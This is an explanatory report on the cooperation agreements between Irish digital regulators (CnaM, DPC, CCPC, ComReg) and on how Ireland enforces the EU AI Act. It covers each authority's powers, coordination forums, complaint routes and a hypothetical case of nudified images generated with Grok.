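| Scope | DSA matters only | All statutory functions |
| Early consultation | Yes, on issues with significant implications | Yes, in the same terms |
| Sharing drafts for comment | Yes | No clause |
| Relevant information | "May" notify the other | "Will endeavour" to notify the other; no obligation to share |
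| Complaints | Transfer through AGORA | A shared interest in supporting complainants; no transfer procedure |
| Forbearance | Yes, after notice | No clause |
| Identical issues | Must consult first | No clause |
| Exception for GDPR procedure | No | Yes |
| Contact points | None specified | One senior post in each body |
| Legally binding | No | No |
| Review | After one year | After one year |
| Termination | Written notice | Three months' written notice |

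A company cannot enforce either agreement. Both state that they create no legally binding obligations and that a regulator's failure to follow them does not invalidate the use of its powers. This applies even to the clause on identical issues, so a marketplace could not overturn a CnaM decision merely because CnaM had failed to consult the CCPC under the agreement. It would have to rely on other law. The DSA requires authorities in the same country to cooperate closely, and the court-made duty to consult applies regardless of the agreements. The disclosure clause in the DPC agreement acknowledges the EU duty of sincere cooperation.

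The forbearance clause makes the most practical difference to a company facing two inquiries. If CnaM and the CCPC are both looking at a marketplace under the DSA, the clause gives one of them an agreed way to withdraw. The marketplace could suggest this, but only the other regulator gets the opportunity to respond.

A video app facing both CnaM and the DPC should plan for two complete inquiries with separate timetables. The DPC could still choose to wait for CnaM, and EU law may sometimes require one of them to wait. But the DPC would find it hard to make a general promise to hold off, since Article 57 of the GDPR obliges it to handle the complaints it receives and investigate them to an appropriate extent. That difficulty, along with the lack of any provision on the matter in section 32, may be why the agreement has no such clause.

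The app should also be careful about which documents it gives CnaM, because CnaM may share them with the DPC if the law permits, and the agreement does not require either regulator to tell the app. The app may also have to supply the same document to both regulators, because neither has to pass it on. If both inquiries end in fines, the app's lawyers will probably ask for evidence that the regulators consulted each other, since coordination is one of the conditions for punishing the same conduct twice.

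CnaM's agreement with the DPC does not mention AI or recommender systems, but it covers all statutory functions, so it applies to a feed or a chatbot whenever one of those functions does. Section 63 of the Irish AI Act of 2026 separately provides for agreements on AI. However, CnaM and the DPC have not published a procedure specifically for recommender cases, such as a rule on which regulator first examines a switch that turns off profiling.

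### The agreements with ComReg and the missing pairs

The CCPC and ComReg have the most detailed arrangement, although it has little to do with platforms. The CCPC's *Co-operation Agreement* with ComReg (2025) dates from 8 July 2025 and replaces one from 2015. Both bodies can enforce the Consumer Protection Act 2007 and the Consumer Rights Act 2022 against phone companies, internet providers and premium-rate services, so they need to agree which of them will act.

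The two regulators first try to agree which of them is best placed to lead, and the other then holds off. Either may also ask the other to hold off, and the other may not unreasonably refuse or delay. They also undertake not to both bring proceedings against the same party over the same alleged breach. When they agree to bring a court case about premium-rate services, they split the costs equally.

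The bar on double proceedings comes from section 19 of the 2014 Act that created the CCPC. According to Revised Acts' *Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2014* (2014), every agreement under that section must include one. Section 45 of the Digital Services Act 2024 has no such requirement, so a phone company has a published assurance that an online marketplace lacks. Although the CCPC agreement has no disclaimer of legal force, the assurance is weaker than it looks because the agreement preserves each regulator's freedom to use its powers, and under section 19 a breach would not invalidate what the regulator did.

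Competition law in telecoms has separate rules. ComReg gained the power to investigate anti-competitive conduct in the sector in 2007. The *Communications Regulation (Amendment) Act 2007* (Revised Acts, 2007) contains a way to settle disputes that none of the newer agreements has. If ComReg and the Competition Authority, the CCPC's predecessor, could not agree on which of them should act, either could ask the enterprise minister to decide, and the decision was final. Neither could prosecute a company for an offence that the other had already prosecuted. A June 2008 agreement between the Competition Authority (2008) and ComReg added consultation and information-sharing, and left a December 2002 agreement in place.

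CnaM and the CCPC also inherited an agreement that their predecessors, the Broadcasting Commission of Ireland and the Competition Authority, made on 19 December 2002 (Competition Authority, 2002). The 2024 agreement expressly preserves it. The 2002 agreement deals with competition between businesses, so it might apply if a complaint about radio advertising concerned both regulators. Each may hold off if the other is acting, and they must consult each other when they face the same competition issue. The published text mistakenly defines the parties as the Competition Authority and the Commission for Energy Regulation, presumably because someone copied the definition from another agreement. The error has long been on the website but seems harmless.

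The other three pairs of regulators do not appear to have published an agreement. The Data Protection Commission's *Our National Work*, a web page about its domestic cooperation, lists only its agreement with CnaM and the *Short Guide*.

| Pair | Published agreement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| CnaM and CCPC | May 2024; December 2002 | DSA; competition |
| CnaM and DPC | October 2025 | All statutory functions |
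| CCPC and ComReg | July 2025; June 2008; December 2002 | Consumer protection in telecoms; competition in telecoms |
| DPC and CCPC | None found | – |
| DPC and ComReg | None found | – |
| CnaM and ComReg | None found | – |

The gap between the DPC and the CCPC is the most serious, because together they police the manipulative designs that the DSA's ban doesn't cover. Section 19 has allowed them to make an agreement since 2014. It also requires them to publish any agreement online, so the absence of a published one is fairly good evidence that none exists. An agreement under section 19 would have to include forbearance and the bar on double proceedings, and the DPC might be reluctant to accept either, for the reason given above.

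It is harder to be sure about CnaM and ComReg, because section 32 allows CnaM to leave an agreement unpublished. The gap probably matters little, because ComReg has only a very small role in what platforms show their users. The DPC and ComReg have more in common, since one of ComReg's objectives is to contribute to a high level of protection for personal data and privacy.

### Evidence that the regulators use the agreements

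In 2024 CnaM received 322 complaints under the DSA and sent 12 of them (just under 4%) to the CCPC, according to its *Annual Activity Report Pursuant to art. 55 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). All 12 concerned Articles 30 and 31, two of the three marketplace articles that the CCPC enforces. The CCPC assessed each complaint and invited the marketplace to respond. Neither regulator opened a formal investigation because of a complaint that year.

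These transfers show that the route works, but they may not have resulted from the agreement, because the DSA already requires a coordinator to pass on complaints that belong to another authority. Similarly, Coimisiún na Meán reported regular contact with the DPC in 2024, well before the two had an agreement.

The CCPC's annual report for 2025 confirms that the CCPC receives marketplace complaints through AGORA. The main problem people reported was difficulty identifying traders, often because the details were incomplete or unclear. The report does not give the number of complaints. In December 2025 the CCPC also checked whether marketplaces clearly displayed key information about traders, but it describes this as its own sweep, not as joint work with CnaM.

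The joint statement on children is the clearest product of the DPC agreement so far. There appears to be no public record of either regulator forbearing under the 2024 agreement, or of CnaM and the DPC coordinating a particular investigation under the DPC agreement. Some of this work would be confidential, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

The first review of CnaM's agreement with the CCPC was due in May 2025, and the first review of its agreement with the DPC was due on 16 October 2026. Neither agreement requires the regulators to publish the results, and no findings from either review appear to be public. Both agreements renew automatically for three years at a time, so they can continue even if a review is late.

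## Who supervises AI in Ireland, and how do the four regulators fit in?

Fifteen public authorities share the enforcement of the EU AI Act in Ireland, including all four members of the Digital Regulators Group. The new AI Office of Ireland coordinates the authorities but has no power to overrule them. The European Commission, however, enforces the Act's rules for AI built into the largest platforms.

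The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Article 50 sets transparency requirements, such as making clear to a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. These rules apply directly in every member state, but Ireland had to decide who would enforce them and with what powers.

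### Which regulator covers which AI systems?

On 4 March 2025 the Government chose a "distributed model", in which existing regulators enforce the EU AI Act in their own sectors, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025). The first legal step was a ministerial order signed on 25 July, S.I. 366 of 2025, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book, 2025). It made several regulators market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems against the Act and enforce it. These included the DPC, the CCPC and ComReg, but not CnaM.

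CnaM was one of five more bodies that the Government agreed to add that July. By 16 September, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) had welcomed 15 authorities to a national committee on the Act. Thirteen are regulators or other public bodies, and two are government ministers. The Department's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) designated further market surveillance authorities from 31 July 2026.

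The table compares the original order with the wider roles planned in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the February outline of the new law.

| Regulator | Role under S.I. 366 as signed in 2025 | Further role planned in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CnaM | None | Article 50 and some banned practices, for online platforms, audiovisual media and radio |
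| DPC | High-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, justice and elections (Article 74(8)) | Some banned practices and some other high-risk systems |
| CCPC | AI in toys, and in protective equipment and gas appliances for home use | None |
| ComReg | AI in radio equipment; supervision of the bodies that certify it | High-risk AI in digital infrastructure |

The roles of the CCPC and ComReg follow from their existing work on product safety. A CCPC inspector who already checks toys would also check an AI system that acts as a toy's safety component. The division between CnaM's and the DPC's roles is less clear, because the February plan assigns each of them "certain parts" of the list of banned practices without identifying the parts.

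### What powers do they have?

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (No. 31 of 2026), which the President signed on 21 July, gives the market surveillance authorities powers to investigate and punish. Their officers can inspect premises, demand training data and, in limited circumstances, obtain a system's source code. They can also order a company to stop supplying a system.

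Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but are capped at €1 million for public bodies, according to the law firm William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026). Under the general procedure, an officer refers a case to an independent adjudicator, the authority adopts the adjudicator's finding, and the fine takes effect once the High Court confirms it. The CCPC has a separate procedure under its 2014 Act.

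Nearly all of the Irish AI Act came into force on 31 July 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) excludes only two paragraphs of the definition that determines which authorities can use the general fines procedure. Some authorities are still waiting for powers. The Workplace Relations Commission (WRC), which covers AI in employment, expects further legislation to give it supervision and enforcement powers (*WRC Role under EU AI Act*).

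### Why the AI Office has no sector of its own

The AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, opened on 31 July 2026 with Paul Byrne as its first chief executive. The February outline would have made it both a market surveillance authority and Ireland's single point of contact, which deals with the Commission and other member states. The Bill published in June kept only the role of single point of contact.

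That change created a legal problem because, as William Fry pointed out, Article 70(2) of the EU AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The Oireachtas still passed the Bill without amendment. The law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reported an intention to designate the Office as one after all, by statutory instrument. A minister can do this without a new Act because the Irish AI Act takes its list of market surveillance authorities from S.I. 366 as amended.

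The dispute matters more for Ireland's compliance with EU law than for companies, because even under the February outline the Office would have had no sector to supervise. Its main functions under section 9 are to coordinate the other authorities, help them share information, support joint investigations and give them access to technical and legal expertise. It must also promote AI innovation.

The enterprise minister can direct the Office to comply with government policy on AI. But *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026), explains that this power does not extend to the Office's coordination work. This limit is an important safeguard for the independence of CnaM and the DPC.

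### How the authorities are meant to coordinate

Section 45 requires the Office to set up a forum in which the competent authorities cooperate and exchange information. Under the February outline, the Office would have chaired the forum and provided its secretariat, and members would have met at least quarterly. The Oireachtas instead enacted a single sentence, with no timetable, chair or deadline for a first meeting. The forum therefore has a statutory basis, which the Digital Regulators Group lacks, but the law does not guarantee that it will meet often.

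Section 61 sets out a more detailed procedure for complaints. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority or to the Office. The Office makes an initial assessment and can then send the complaint to an Irish authority or to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It must tell the complainant in writing if it does. An authority that receives a complaint can dismiss it as trivial or vexatious, deal with it, pass it on or take no further action. Section 61 doesn't require the authority to tell the complainant that it has passed the complaint on, and nobody can make the final decision if two authorities each think the other should take it.

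In practice, the Office may become the usual place to complain. The WRC already directs people to the Office's complaint form. It also warns that a complaint under the EU AI Act leads to oversight of the system but not to compensation for the person. Someone rejected by unfair recruitment software may therefore also need to bring an ordinary equality claim.

Section 60 requires each market surveillance authority that sends an annual report to the Commission under Article 74(2) to copy it to the AI Office and the CCPC. These reports cover findings that may interest competition authorities, so the CCPC could learn from another regulator's AI work that a company may be abusing its market power.

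Section 63 of the Act also allows a new kind of cooperation agreement. It must let the parties share the information they need for their work on the EU AI Act, and let each party refrain from acting where another is already doing so. The parties must publish the agreement and send it to the relevant ministers within a month. As with the older agreements, a regulator's failure to comply does not invalidate its decisions.

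The 2025 agreement between CnaM and the DPC has no forbearance clause, but any agreement they made under section 63 would have to include one. That clause would cover only their work on the EU AI Act, so the DPC would still have to handle complaints under the GDPR.

Section 63 also allows agreements between more than two parties. All four members of the Digital Regulators Group are eligible, so they could make one agreement in place of some of the missing two-party agreements, at least for AI. But the section provides only that authorities "may" make agreements, so they don't have to fill these gaps.

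### When can CnaM or the DPC ask for a test?

CnaM and the DPC have a second role as two of the nine bodies listed in Section 53 that protect fundamental rights. The others include the Ombudsman for Children and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. Of the nine, only CnaM and the DPC are also among the 15 competent authorities.

Suppose a company sells an AI system intended to influence how people vote, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. CnaM suspects that the system treats some groups of voters unlawfully. Under section 59, the process would work as follows:

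1. CnaM asks for the system's documentation and informs the market surveillance authority, which for election systems is the DPC.
2. If the documentation does not settle the matter, CnaM sends the DPC a reasoned request for a test.
3. The DPC considers the request and tells CnaM what it proposes to do.
4. If the DPC proposes a test, it must organise one and give CnaM the results.

CnaM can therefore ask for a test but not insist on one. The power will also have limited use for now, because many companies will not have to keep the documentation the process depends on until the rules for high-risk AI apply. An EU amending law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including this one, until 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as toys start on 2 August 2028.

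### Who supervises AI inside the largest platforms?

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also moved work from national regulators to the European AI Office. Article 75 of the EU AI Act originally gave the Office power over an AI system only if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Office now also has power over AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems.

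The European AI Office has exclusive competence over the systems in its remit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Office may still refer some complaints about those systems to the national authorities.

This change greatly reduces what CnaM can do under the EU AI Act. If a very large platform adds a chatbot without telling users that it is a machine, the European AI Office in Brussels handles the case. Under the February plan, CnaM would supervise only smaller platforms and broadcasters, such as a radio station that uses a cloned voice. The change also means that the AI Act will not give Ireland the leading role it has under the GDPR, because many of the AI companies with European headquarters in Ireland make both a chatbot and the model it runs on, and the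 AI Office supervises those chatbots too.

For example, Shrishak (2025), in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*, told the Government that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted to complain about TikTok's recommender system but could not do so when penalties for banned practices began on 2 August 2025, because Ireland had not named an authority to receive the complaint. S.I. 366 followed three weeks after that letter, but it did not assign the banned practices to any particular regulator. Because TikTok is a very large platform, the same complaint would now go to the European AI Office. The council would still have to show that the feed amounts to a banned practice, such as harmful manipulation, which is much harder than showing that it is bad for children.

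### Sexualised images and Grok

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is a useful test of these rules. Suppose someone gives Grok a photograph of a classmate, asks it to remove her clothes and posts the result on X.

The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). The ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The table compares Grok with a small nudification app whose Ireland-based developer uses another company's model.

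| Law | Question | Grok on X | Small Irish app |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2026 | Is the tool banned? | European AI Office | An Irish market surveillance authority |
| GDPR | Was it lawful to use the girl's photograph? | DPC, with its European counterparts | DPC |
| DSA, systemic risks | Did the platform assess and reduce the danger? | European Commission | Not applicable |
| DSA, reporting illegal content | Could she easily report the image? | CnaM or the Commission | CnaM, if the app also hosts users' posts |

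For images made before 2 December, regulators have to rely on the GDPR and the DSA. Those laws remain important after that date because the ban applies to the tool. The girl will probably care most about getting the image removed, which depends on how X handles her report.

The DPC keeps its role in both cases because a recognisable photograph of a person is personal data, whatever software alters it. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how, between 2021 and 2025, its staff also advised technology companies on new AI products before launch, through a voluntary process separate from formal inquiries. Such advice could prevent more harm than a fine years later, but only if companies choose to take part.

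The Irish authority that would enforce the new ban against the small app is harder to identify. The February plan split the banned practices among CnaM, the DPC, the Central Bank and the WRC, but EU legislators agreed the nudification ban only in May, and the Irish AI Act does not assign it to a regulator. CnaM would be a sensible choice because of its online safety work, as would the DPC because the app processes photographs of real people. According to Matheson, the minister expected a second Bill in autumn 2026 to deal with the Omnibus. In the meantime, a victim can complain to the AI Office and leave it to find the right authority.

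### Is responsibility spread too thinly?

The Government argues that the distributed model builds on the "deep knowledge and expertise" of existing regulators. An experienced medical device inspector is better placed than a general AI inspector to judge whether an AI diagnosis tool is safe. Companies can also keep dealing with a regulator they know. Spain instead created a dedicated AI supervision agency, which Lynch and Davis describe as the first in the EU.

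The objection is that Ireland has spread limited expertise across many bodies. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*, an official at the Department of Enterprise counted 13 competent authorities, nine fundamental rights bodies and four notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that certify products. Some bodies appear more than once in that count. Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and several other subjects. A small regulator, such as the one for railways, seems unlikely to meet that standard alone. Lynch and Davis suggest that the AI Office's duty to provide access to expertise may be intended to meet this requirement.

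Funding is another difficulty. The February outline included a levy to pay for the authorities' new work, but the Bill dropped it, and William Fry identified their funding as an open question. The four digital regulators had written to the Government about their lack of resources two months before the outline.

The model seems well suited to AI in products, where sectors have fairly clear edges and the long delay gives regulators time to hire. It is weaker for the banned practices, because the bans already apply and cut across sectors. A tool that exploits vulnerable people could appear in a bank, a workplace or a social network. Shrishak's letter was about this part of the Act, and in response the February plan divided the list of banned practices among four bodies. A single lead authority for these practices would have been simpler, even with sector regulators handling everything else.

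### What is left for the Digital Regulators Group?

The new forum overlaps with the Digital Regulators Group, since all four of the group's members are competent authorities under the EU AI Act. But the forum's remit is limited to that Act, and it also has to serve the authorities responsible for railways, boats and electricity, which have little interest in how a social network ranks videos.

The group is therefore the better place to discuss an AI product that raises questions under several digital laws. In the Grok example, the European AI Office would enforce the ban, leaving the Irish authorities with work mostly under the GDPR and the DSA. CnaM and the DPC would need to coordinate on that work, which would fall largely outside the forum's remit. The same is true of the Meta investigations into hidden feed settings.

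The Government appears to have intended the two bodies to exist side by side, since it promised in its 2026 Strategy to strengthen the group while planning the AI Office. But the Irish AI Act does not give the group a seat in the forum or make it a party to section 63 agreements, so any link between them depends on the four regulators, which will send staff to both. The forum could sensibly settle which authority takes a case under the EU AI Act, while the group deals with what the other digital laws require of the same product.
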